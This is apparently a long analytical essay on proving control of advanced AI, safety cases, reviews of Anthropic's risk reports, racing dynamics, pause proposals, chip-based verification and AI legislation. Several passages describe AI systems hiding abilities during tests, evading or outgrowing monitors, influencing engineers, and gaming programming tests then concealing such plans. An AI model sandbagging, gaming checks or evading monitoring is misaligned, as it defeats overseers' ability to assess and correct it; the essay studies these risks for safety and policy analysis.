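Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including situations nobody thought to test. It also holds whether or not the system detects that someone is watching.

The theorem behind one argument that control is impossible has a version about harm, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Suppose somebody had written a procedure that always decided correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

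1. Take any program and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs the original one, sealed off so that it can do no harm, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original one finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

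This argument applies to all programs, not only intelligent ones. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print "hello", although a programmer can easily prove the answer for many particular programs.

A regulator could use a checker that is allowed to return "cannot tell", and refuse permission whenever it returns that result. Such a checker could always be right when it returned "safe", but the regulator would reject some harmless programs. The regulator could also require developers to supply a proof with each system. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is extremely hard.

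Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Nobody could check in advance everything such a system might do. People could restrict it to actions that a checker can verify, but they would lose anything useful it could have done outside those limits. The theorem is therefore better evidence that safety conflicts with usefulness than that superintelligence cannot be contained, as the paper's title claims.

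In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, did what the specification required. Their proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. But programmers had written seL4 with a proof in mind, while a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that no slight change to a certain picture will alter the label a network gives it. The property that people can always shut a system down is much harder even to define in terms of a network's numbers.

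### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, propose a framework for giving AI systems such guarantees. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, checkable by others, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

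In a hypothetical example, an AI plans how to run a power grid. The world model covers the generators, the cables and the likely range of demand, and the specification forbids overloading any cable. The AI proposes a plan, and a separate program carries it out only if there is a proof that no cable will overload. Nobody has to know the AI's goals or how it works. Engineers could also build and check the separate program before anyone trained the AI, which is the order safety advocates want.

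The main objection is that the proof covers only what is in the world model. The AI might influence the engineers who read its plans, or exploit a fault in the computer it runs on. If the model leaves out these possibilities, people can lose control of the AI even if the proof is flawless.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be imperfect. It can include uncertainty, in which case the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. But that limit does not cover the chance that the model omits something important. Experts would still have to judge that chance, and a stricter proof would not reduce it.

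Writing the specification is difficult too. Song and colleagues distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof helps only with verification. They describe an AI system that found ways to pass tests of its programming work without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide the plans. If a specification is badly written, a system could be proven to meet it and still reliably do the wrong thing.

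The approach is most promising where scientists understand the environment well and can say exactly what must not happen. A power grid nearly meets those conditions, but the human body and politics do not. Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk depended on superintelligence curing disease and reversing ageing, and nobody has a complete world model for either task. A society that allowed only provably safe AI might therefore have to wait a long time for those benefits.

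### A safety case in miniature

Because neither tests nor proofs are likely to be enough, developers need a way to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case does this by breaking a general claim into narrower ones and giving evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent, which will work on its software for a year, will not take over its computers. In outline, the case might look like this:

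| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is too weak to take over the computers | Skilled testers help it try on a copy of the network, and it fails | The agent held back, or a stronger model replaces it |
| It would not try | It behaves well in a wide range of realistic tests | It recognised the tests |
| Monitoring would stop it if it tried | Testers instruct it to misbehave, and the monitors catch it | It held back, or the monitors later stop working |

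A takeover requires all three claims to be false. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Several layers of defence are attractive because none of them has to be very reliable.

But the chances are not independent, because one fact could undermine all three claims. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the agent systematically hides its abilities and aims during tests, and that all three claims are false if it does. The total risk is then about 2.1 percent, some 20 times the figure obtained by multiplying. Adding a fourth claim that relied on the same tests would barely reduce the risk. A convincing safety case therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, or separate evidence that the agent is not hiding anything.

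Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes a similar argument at much greater length. The part on misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects it in most situations and that Anthropic has not noticed. Another is that if a model did have it, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For that danger, Anthropic is therefore relying much more on the model's aims and abilities than on safeguards.

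Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Engineers who use fault trees for a nuclear plant make the same claim, but they can defend it more easily. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment assumes people can list most kinds of failure in advance. That assumption suits machines with well-understood parts. AI systems work in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so a list of their possible failures is more likely to be incomplete.

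A safety case that is sound when written may later stop being true. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for misuse had a gap that the company missed for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control, but it shows why a safety case should include regular checks that the safeguards are working, as well as evidence that they worked when tested.

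### When a system is no longer too weak

The claim that a system is too weak to cause a disaster has a great advantage over the other claims in a safety case, because it holds whatever the system's aims are. Testers don't have to work out those aims or prove that their monitors would catch the system misbehaving. A model that can't plan a long operation or break into a well-defended computer still can't do so if its aims are harmful.

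Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's case depends heavily on this claim. They reviewed the case in October for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one.

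The three reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Some examples in the internal version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

The argument from weakness stops working as models improve, and it can't apply to superintelligence. Such a system is by definition capable enough to be dangerous, unless people confine it so tightly that it can't use its abilities. A demonstration of control over superintelligence therefore couldn't use the evidence that METR's reviewers found most convincing for existing models.

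It is hard to tell exactly when the argument stops holding for a given danger. Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low" in its February 2026 report and "low" in August. According to the blogger's summary, the company also became less sure of its low rating for the risk from automated AI research, because models now score near the top of its best tests. A model that fails half of a hard test is clearly below the level the test represents, but once a model passes everything, developers can't tell how far above that level it is. They then have to write harder tests or rely on judgement.

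METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the company's warning came late, although no catastrophe followed.

A model can be safe without its developer having shown that it is, as an earlier review illustrates. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the basis of Anthropic's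 report alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, which could have satisfied a regulator who wanted only to know whether the model was dangerous. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic's report would still not have been enough for permission to go ahead. Some people would see this as a needless delay. Supporters of the burden of proof would say that a company that reaches the right answer with inadequate evidence may be wrong next time.

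If developers can no longer rely on models being too weak to cause harm, they have to rely more on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The method works only if dangerous plans leave traces that a monitor can recognise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. As models become more capable, developers may therefore depend more on monitoring while becoming less able to do it.

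### What would count as progress

Researchers can make progress without a complete demonstration of control. Song and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of losing control by measuring abilities that could undermine it, such as evading oversight, persuading people and acquiring money or computing power. They also want to know how often and why AI systems use those abilities against their developers' wishes. Finally, they suggest trying to estimate the probability that each of the most promising control methods would succeed.

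People on both sides of the argument about prohibition could support this research. The *Singapore Consensus* had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from MIRI and ControlAI, all in a personal capacity.

Song and colleagues mention nested oversight, a method in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones. People might start with a system they can check themselves, use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, and continue step by step. Suppose there are ten steps before superintelligence and each has an independent 99 percent chance of working. The whole chain then has about a 90 percent chance of working (0.99^10). For the chain to work 99.9 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.99 percent of the time. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take about 30,000 representative trials without a failure at every step.

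Measuring the success rate of even one step would be progress, especially if researchers also measured how it changed as the systems became more capable. If the rate fell with each generation, the developer would have a reason to stop before the method stopped working. If it stayed high, that would be some evidence for relying on the method again, though not proof that it would work for a system unlike any researchers had studied.

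Developers could also publish predictions before training each new model, stating what it will be able to do and how reliably their monitors will catch it misbehaving. Outsiders could then compare the predictions with the results. A series of accurate predictions would be better evidence about the next model than millions of tests that the last one passed, because it would show that the developer understands how models change. Inaccurate predictions would show that the developer should not yet rely on its forecasts when deciding whether to train a stronger model.

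*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to focus on checking companies' safety claims. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, says the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions.

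Commercial secrecy makes it difficult for outside scientists to check a demonstration of control. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators saw a large amount of private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That worry is reasonable for anyone who fears a race, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had particular reason to want to see it. A demonstration that only the developer and a few chosen reviewers could examine might be sound, but it could not produce the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

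## Whether stopping helps if others continue

Developers who estimate a high probability of catastrophe usually cite rivals as their reason for not stopping. They argue that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will build advanced AI first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this argument about states as well as companies, writing that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". More than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote in a July 2026 open letter that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

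### Marginal and total risk

Total risk is the probability that the actions of all developers together lead to catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much one developer's actions change that probability. It is negative if those actions make catastrophe less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could lower total risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one careful company is competing with several less careful ones.

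| What the companies do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All continue | 10% |
| The careful company stops and the others continue | 12% |
| All stop until someone has shown control | 1% |

The careful company's marginal risk is 10 − 12, or −2 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, two points amount to 160 million expected deaths, so the argument for continuing is serious. But if all the companies stopped, the risk would fall by nine points, or 720 million expected deaths. The careful company is therefore right to continue if it can't affect what the others do, even though the companies together are wrong to continue. The racing argument counts only against stopping alone, and people who use it to oppose a joint halt need further reasons.

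Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Whether that comparison fits depends on what the companies want. Suppose the risk would be 1 percent if every company stopped and 6 percent if one careful company continued alone. A company that only wanted to minimise the total risk would stop if it were assured that the others had stopped. A company that valued being first more than avoiding the five extra points of risk would continue unless forced to stop. Sam Altman told reporters in July that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", which suggests that assurance might be enough for OpenAI, though nobody will know until someone offers it.

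### If rivals respond

The 12 percent in the table assumes that the other companies ignore the careful one's decision. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that its example, or the public attention it attracts, leads all of them to stop. The expected risk from stopping is then

q × 1% + (1 − q) × 12%

This is below 10 percent when q is more than 2/11, or about 18 percent. The company could also stop for a trial period and resume if nobody followed, as in the plan Irving defends. If a failed trial raised the total risk only to 10.5 percent, because the company lost a little ground, the trial would be worthwhile whenever q was above about 5 percent.

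There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. If rivals are that responsive, it is harder to treat their behaviour as fixed when considering a halt. Amodei could answer that rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt and attract staff, whereas a halt would require them to give up their business. That seems right, so q is probably much lower for a halt than for a new safety policy, but it only has to reach 5 or 18 percent.

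The company might also be speeding up the race. Suppose its products push rivals to hurry, adding three points to the total risk. If the company stopped, the risk would then be 9 percent instead of 12, so its marginal risk would be +1 point and it should stop even if nobody followed. Amodei admits "a real tension here", because a leading company has more influence on safety but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy on the whole. Whether Anthropic's marginal risk is positive or negative depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

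Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, by contrast, weakens the case for stopping alone. Suppose such a state has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence first if the careful company continues and a 40 percent chance if it stops alone. Someone who considers this outcome a tenth as bad as extinction would add two points to the 10 percent for continuing and four to the 12 percent for stopping alone. If a joint halt still scores 1, q must then exceed 4/15, or about 27 percent, to justify stopping. This threshold is higher for someone who considers an authoritarian victory worse than that.

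Some advocates of a halt want the United States to go first. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the country should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low, far longer than the American lead over China.

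MIRI agrees with the developers that stopping alone achieves little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The paper concludes that the halt has to cover every country.

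Companies have nonetheless slowed down a little on their own. According to Axios, Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can still train models and use them internally during a release pause.

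Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research, and to delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the 14-day wait, if it applied throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. They think the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though they suspect this estimate is slightly low. These steps show that a company can hold back without losing the race, mostly because the resulting delays are so short.

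### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

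Anthropic's reason in the policy is a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

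The company gave other reasons for the change in its post. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and expected that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

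That last reason could equally support keeping the old promise. If nobody can yet build the safeguards that a very capable model needs, a company that had promised to pause without them would have to pause, which was the purpose of the promise. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on the claim about rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

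Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay if it has, or will very soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model could make a strong safety argument and Anthropic could not. Neither condition covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation in the table and the one Anthropic says it fears.

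The policy also has rules for arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead anyway, partly because its own systems add relatively little, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits and a description of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. These rules would make the reasoning visible, but they set no level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

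Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. If that is right, dropping the promise did harm that Anthropic's argument leaves out. Rivals that once copied Anthropic's safety policy might also follow it in weakening their own.

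### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before investors could first trade Anthropic's shares. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a reckless bid for power that it justifies as benefiting everyone.

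*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS, when it announced the statement, accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. The sale also gave Anthropic a large new group of owners who would lose money if it stopped.

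The signatories include Irving, Yampolskiy and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so their agreement is not evidence that a halt is wise. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that despite their disagreements the signatories all saw how dangerous it is when a company comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good".

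That is a fair warning about the racing argument, because every company has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. But it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about itself, and someone could accept every factual charge in the statement and still think that the total risk would be higher without Anthropic. The signatories also overstate one charge when they say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. The company announced the February change in a public post and explained it at length.

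In his second essay on pacing, published twelve days later, Amodei denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Advocates of prohibition think it should be enough that nobody has shown it can be done, which is a much easier condition to meet.

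### A test that every company can pass

Marginal risk is a reasonable standard for some decisions. If anyone can already download five models that explain how to make a certain poison, a sixth that explains it no better adds very little danger, so a regulator would gain almost nothing by banning only the sixth.

The marginal-risk standard fails when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies are about to build the same kind of system, and there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if at least one of them does. Each can truthfully say that the risk would still be 10 percent without it, because the other four would go ahead. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the total risk is 10 percent.

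The total risk can also rise even if every company passes the test, because each company measures the risk it adds from a baseline that its rivals have raised. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk that rival models already pose. If the five companies each release four models a year, and every model adds the full amount, the total rises by two percentage points a year and reaches 10 percent after five years. British nuclear regulators avoid this by setting limits for each site that don't depend on how dangerous other sites are.

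A marginal estimate is also harder to check than a total one. The company, which usually wants to continue, has to estimate the risk in the real world and in an imagined world without the company, then subtract one from the other. In the example, the decision depends on a two-point difference, but the forecasters' estimates of the total differ by far more than that. If the true figure without the careful company were 9.5 percent instead of 12, the conclusion would reverse.

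Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company may be right to regard its rivals' risks as unavoidable, at least until it has tried to persuade them. A government that can bind all the companies in its territory can't treat their risks as unavoidable, so it should consider their total risk. The same is true of several governments acting together. A company could therefore coherently continue to build AI while asking governments to stop every company, including itself.

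The objection that nobody has consented to the risk of AI development does not depend on whether stopping would reduce that risk. If a company builds a system that kills everyone, the victims have not agreed to it just because a rival would have built it a month later. On this view, a company that adds no risk beyond what its rivals would create may do less good by stopping, but it still does not have permission to continue.

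### Cheating and secret programmes

A joint halt only helps if countries keep to it. Sceptics argue that nobody could verify this, so honest countries would stop while a dishonest one continued in secret and won. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible", and he warns that compliance would be hard to check.

In the example, a joint halt would be worse than the race only if cheating were quite likely. Suppose that a secret programme carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, more than the open race, because nobody outside can check its safety work. If the chance of such a programme is s, the expected risk under the halt is 1% × (1 − s) + 15% × s, which is below the race's 10 percent as long as s is less than 9/14, or about 64 percent. Someone who also considers the cheat's sudden power over everyone else as bad as another 15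 percentage points of risk would accept the halt only if s were below about 31 percent. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how easily inspectors could catch a secret programme.

Advocates answer that training advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the blog Continuations, this resembles the way international inspectors account for nuclear material, but chips are easier to track because their supply chain has only a few chokepoints.

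Scher and colleagues would also prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second at full speed. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the limit, so a group that hid only the small number permitted would make slow progress. But 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million, would reach it in two weeks. They would draw only two or three megawatts, as many factories do, so inspectors could not rely on power bills and would have to track where the chips went.

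Reaching that limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing and is not superintelligent. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, after four years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what had previously taken 81 times as much. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Research is much harder to police, because a researcher can work out a better training method without large numbers of chips.

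Inspectors would also have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one, which the proposal allows. The two can be hard to distinguish because reinforcement learning, a form of training, consists largely of running a model many times and then adjusting it. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to help, but no one has produced them yet, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. The researchers admit that inspections might leak sensitive information, that their plan would give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist.

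They nevertheless believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The employees who signed the July letter were less confident, writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI across the industry. The two groups may have different tasks in mind. Inspectors mainly need to find chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs to enforce a halt, but they would also need to judge how fast each company was progressing and how careful it was being to control the pace.

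Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread and training methods improve. Waiting for better inspection tools before agreeing to a halt could therefore leave inspectors with more to find.

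## How the numbers enter politics, law and company rules

Governments would have to want a joint halt, and so far they do not. Their position may depend partly on how voters interpret the catastrophe estimates, which reached far more people in September 2026 than ever before. Axios compared the effect to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would take that as a safety warning, though an AI researcher who says 10 percent may mainly want to convey great uncertainty about a new technology.

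### How warnings of extinction affect opinion

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence threatens everyone's life. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The main question asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

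The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. In fact 54 of the 89 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
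|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the differences between them arose during the event. Newcomers may have moved most because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because they were easier for a practised speaker to sway. Kestin and Soares can't tell these explanations apart without a second audience that listened to a sceptic for the same hour. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

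The audience was also far from typical, since it had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls that used the same sentence. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers by about ten points on the day, but it doesn't show whether the change lasts.

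People who change their estimate of the risk don't necessarily act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

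Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

This method forces people to choose, which makes it good for ranking messages. But it doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked message would persuade many people or none, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anybody later signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could sharply lower the theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

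Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. These explanations come from other psychological research, and the message test did not examine them. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, which affected both public opinion and policy. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

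The two studies are compatible, since a person could leave Soares's talk more worried about extinction and still find unemployment a better reason to write to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and expect the resulting pressure to produce laws against AI risks more generally. That last step is the least certain, because voters angry about chatbots that harm children may get a law about chatbots and children, which would not require anyone to show control over a superintelligence.

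Their paper also came out ten months before Coxon's resignation post. They argued that years of warnings had produced little lasting interest, and noted that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". The 110 million views in September show that a warning of extinction can attract a great deal of attention, at least briefly. According to Axios, though, Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders had also announced the best-known American proposal to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon's post, so the post did not prompt it.

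### Laws that leave the limit open

A legislature that took the estimates seriously could set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a capability threshold, or require developers to show that they would keep control. None of the measures in the next table sets a maximum probability. Most use a company's revenue or the amount of computing in a training run to determine who has to comply.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | What lets a developer proceed |
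|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | The developer's own finding that the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publishing a safety framework and following it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same, with audits by a licensed outside body |
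| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent ban | Superintelligence | Nothing |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations | New federal rules, and then a charter for the company |
| Treaty drafted at MIRI | Training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations | A way to build superintelligence safely |

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the code, each company writes its own "risk acceptance criteria" and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The criteria must include measurable levels of capability, but estimates of probability are optional.

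The code bars a company from proceeding if it finds a risk unacceptable. However, two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed and both comply, as long as each followed its own criteria and could justify them. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but they know what number inspectors will compare the result with.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only inside the company, which matters if the danger starts before release. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control. It does not specify what probability of such harm is acceptable.

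A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a smaller share for larger companies. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because a statement that they "may consider" stopping training is much harder to violate than a commitment to stop at a particular test score.

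Outsiders could address this by judging the framework as well as whether the company follows it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a draft federal law would require large developers to hire an auditor licensed by a federal centre for AI standards. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

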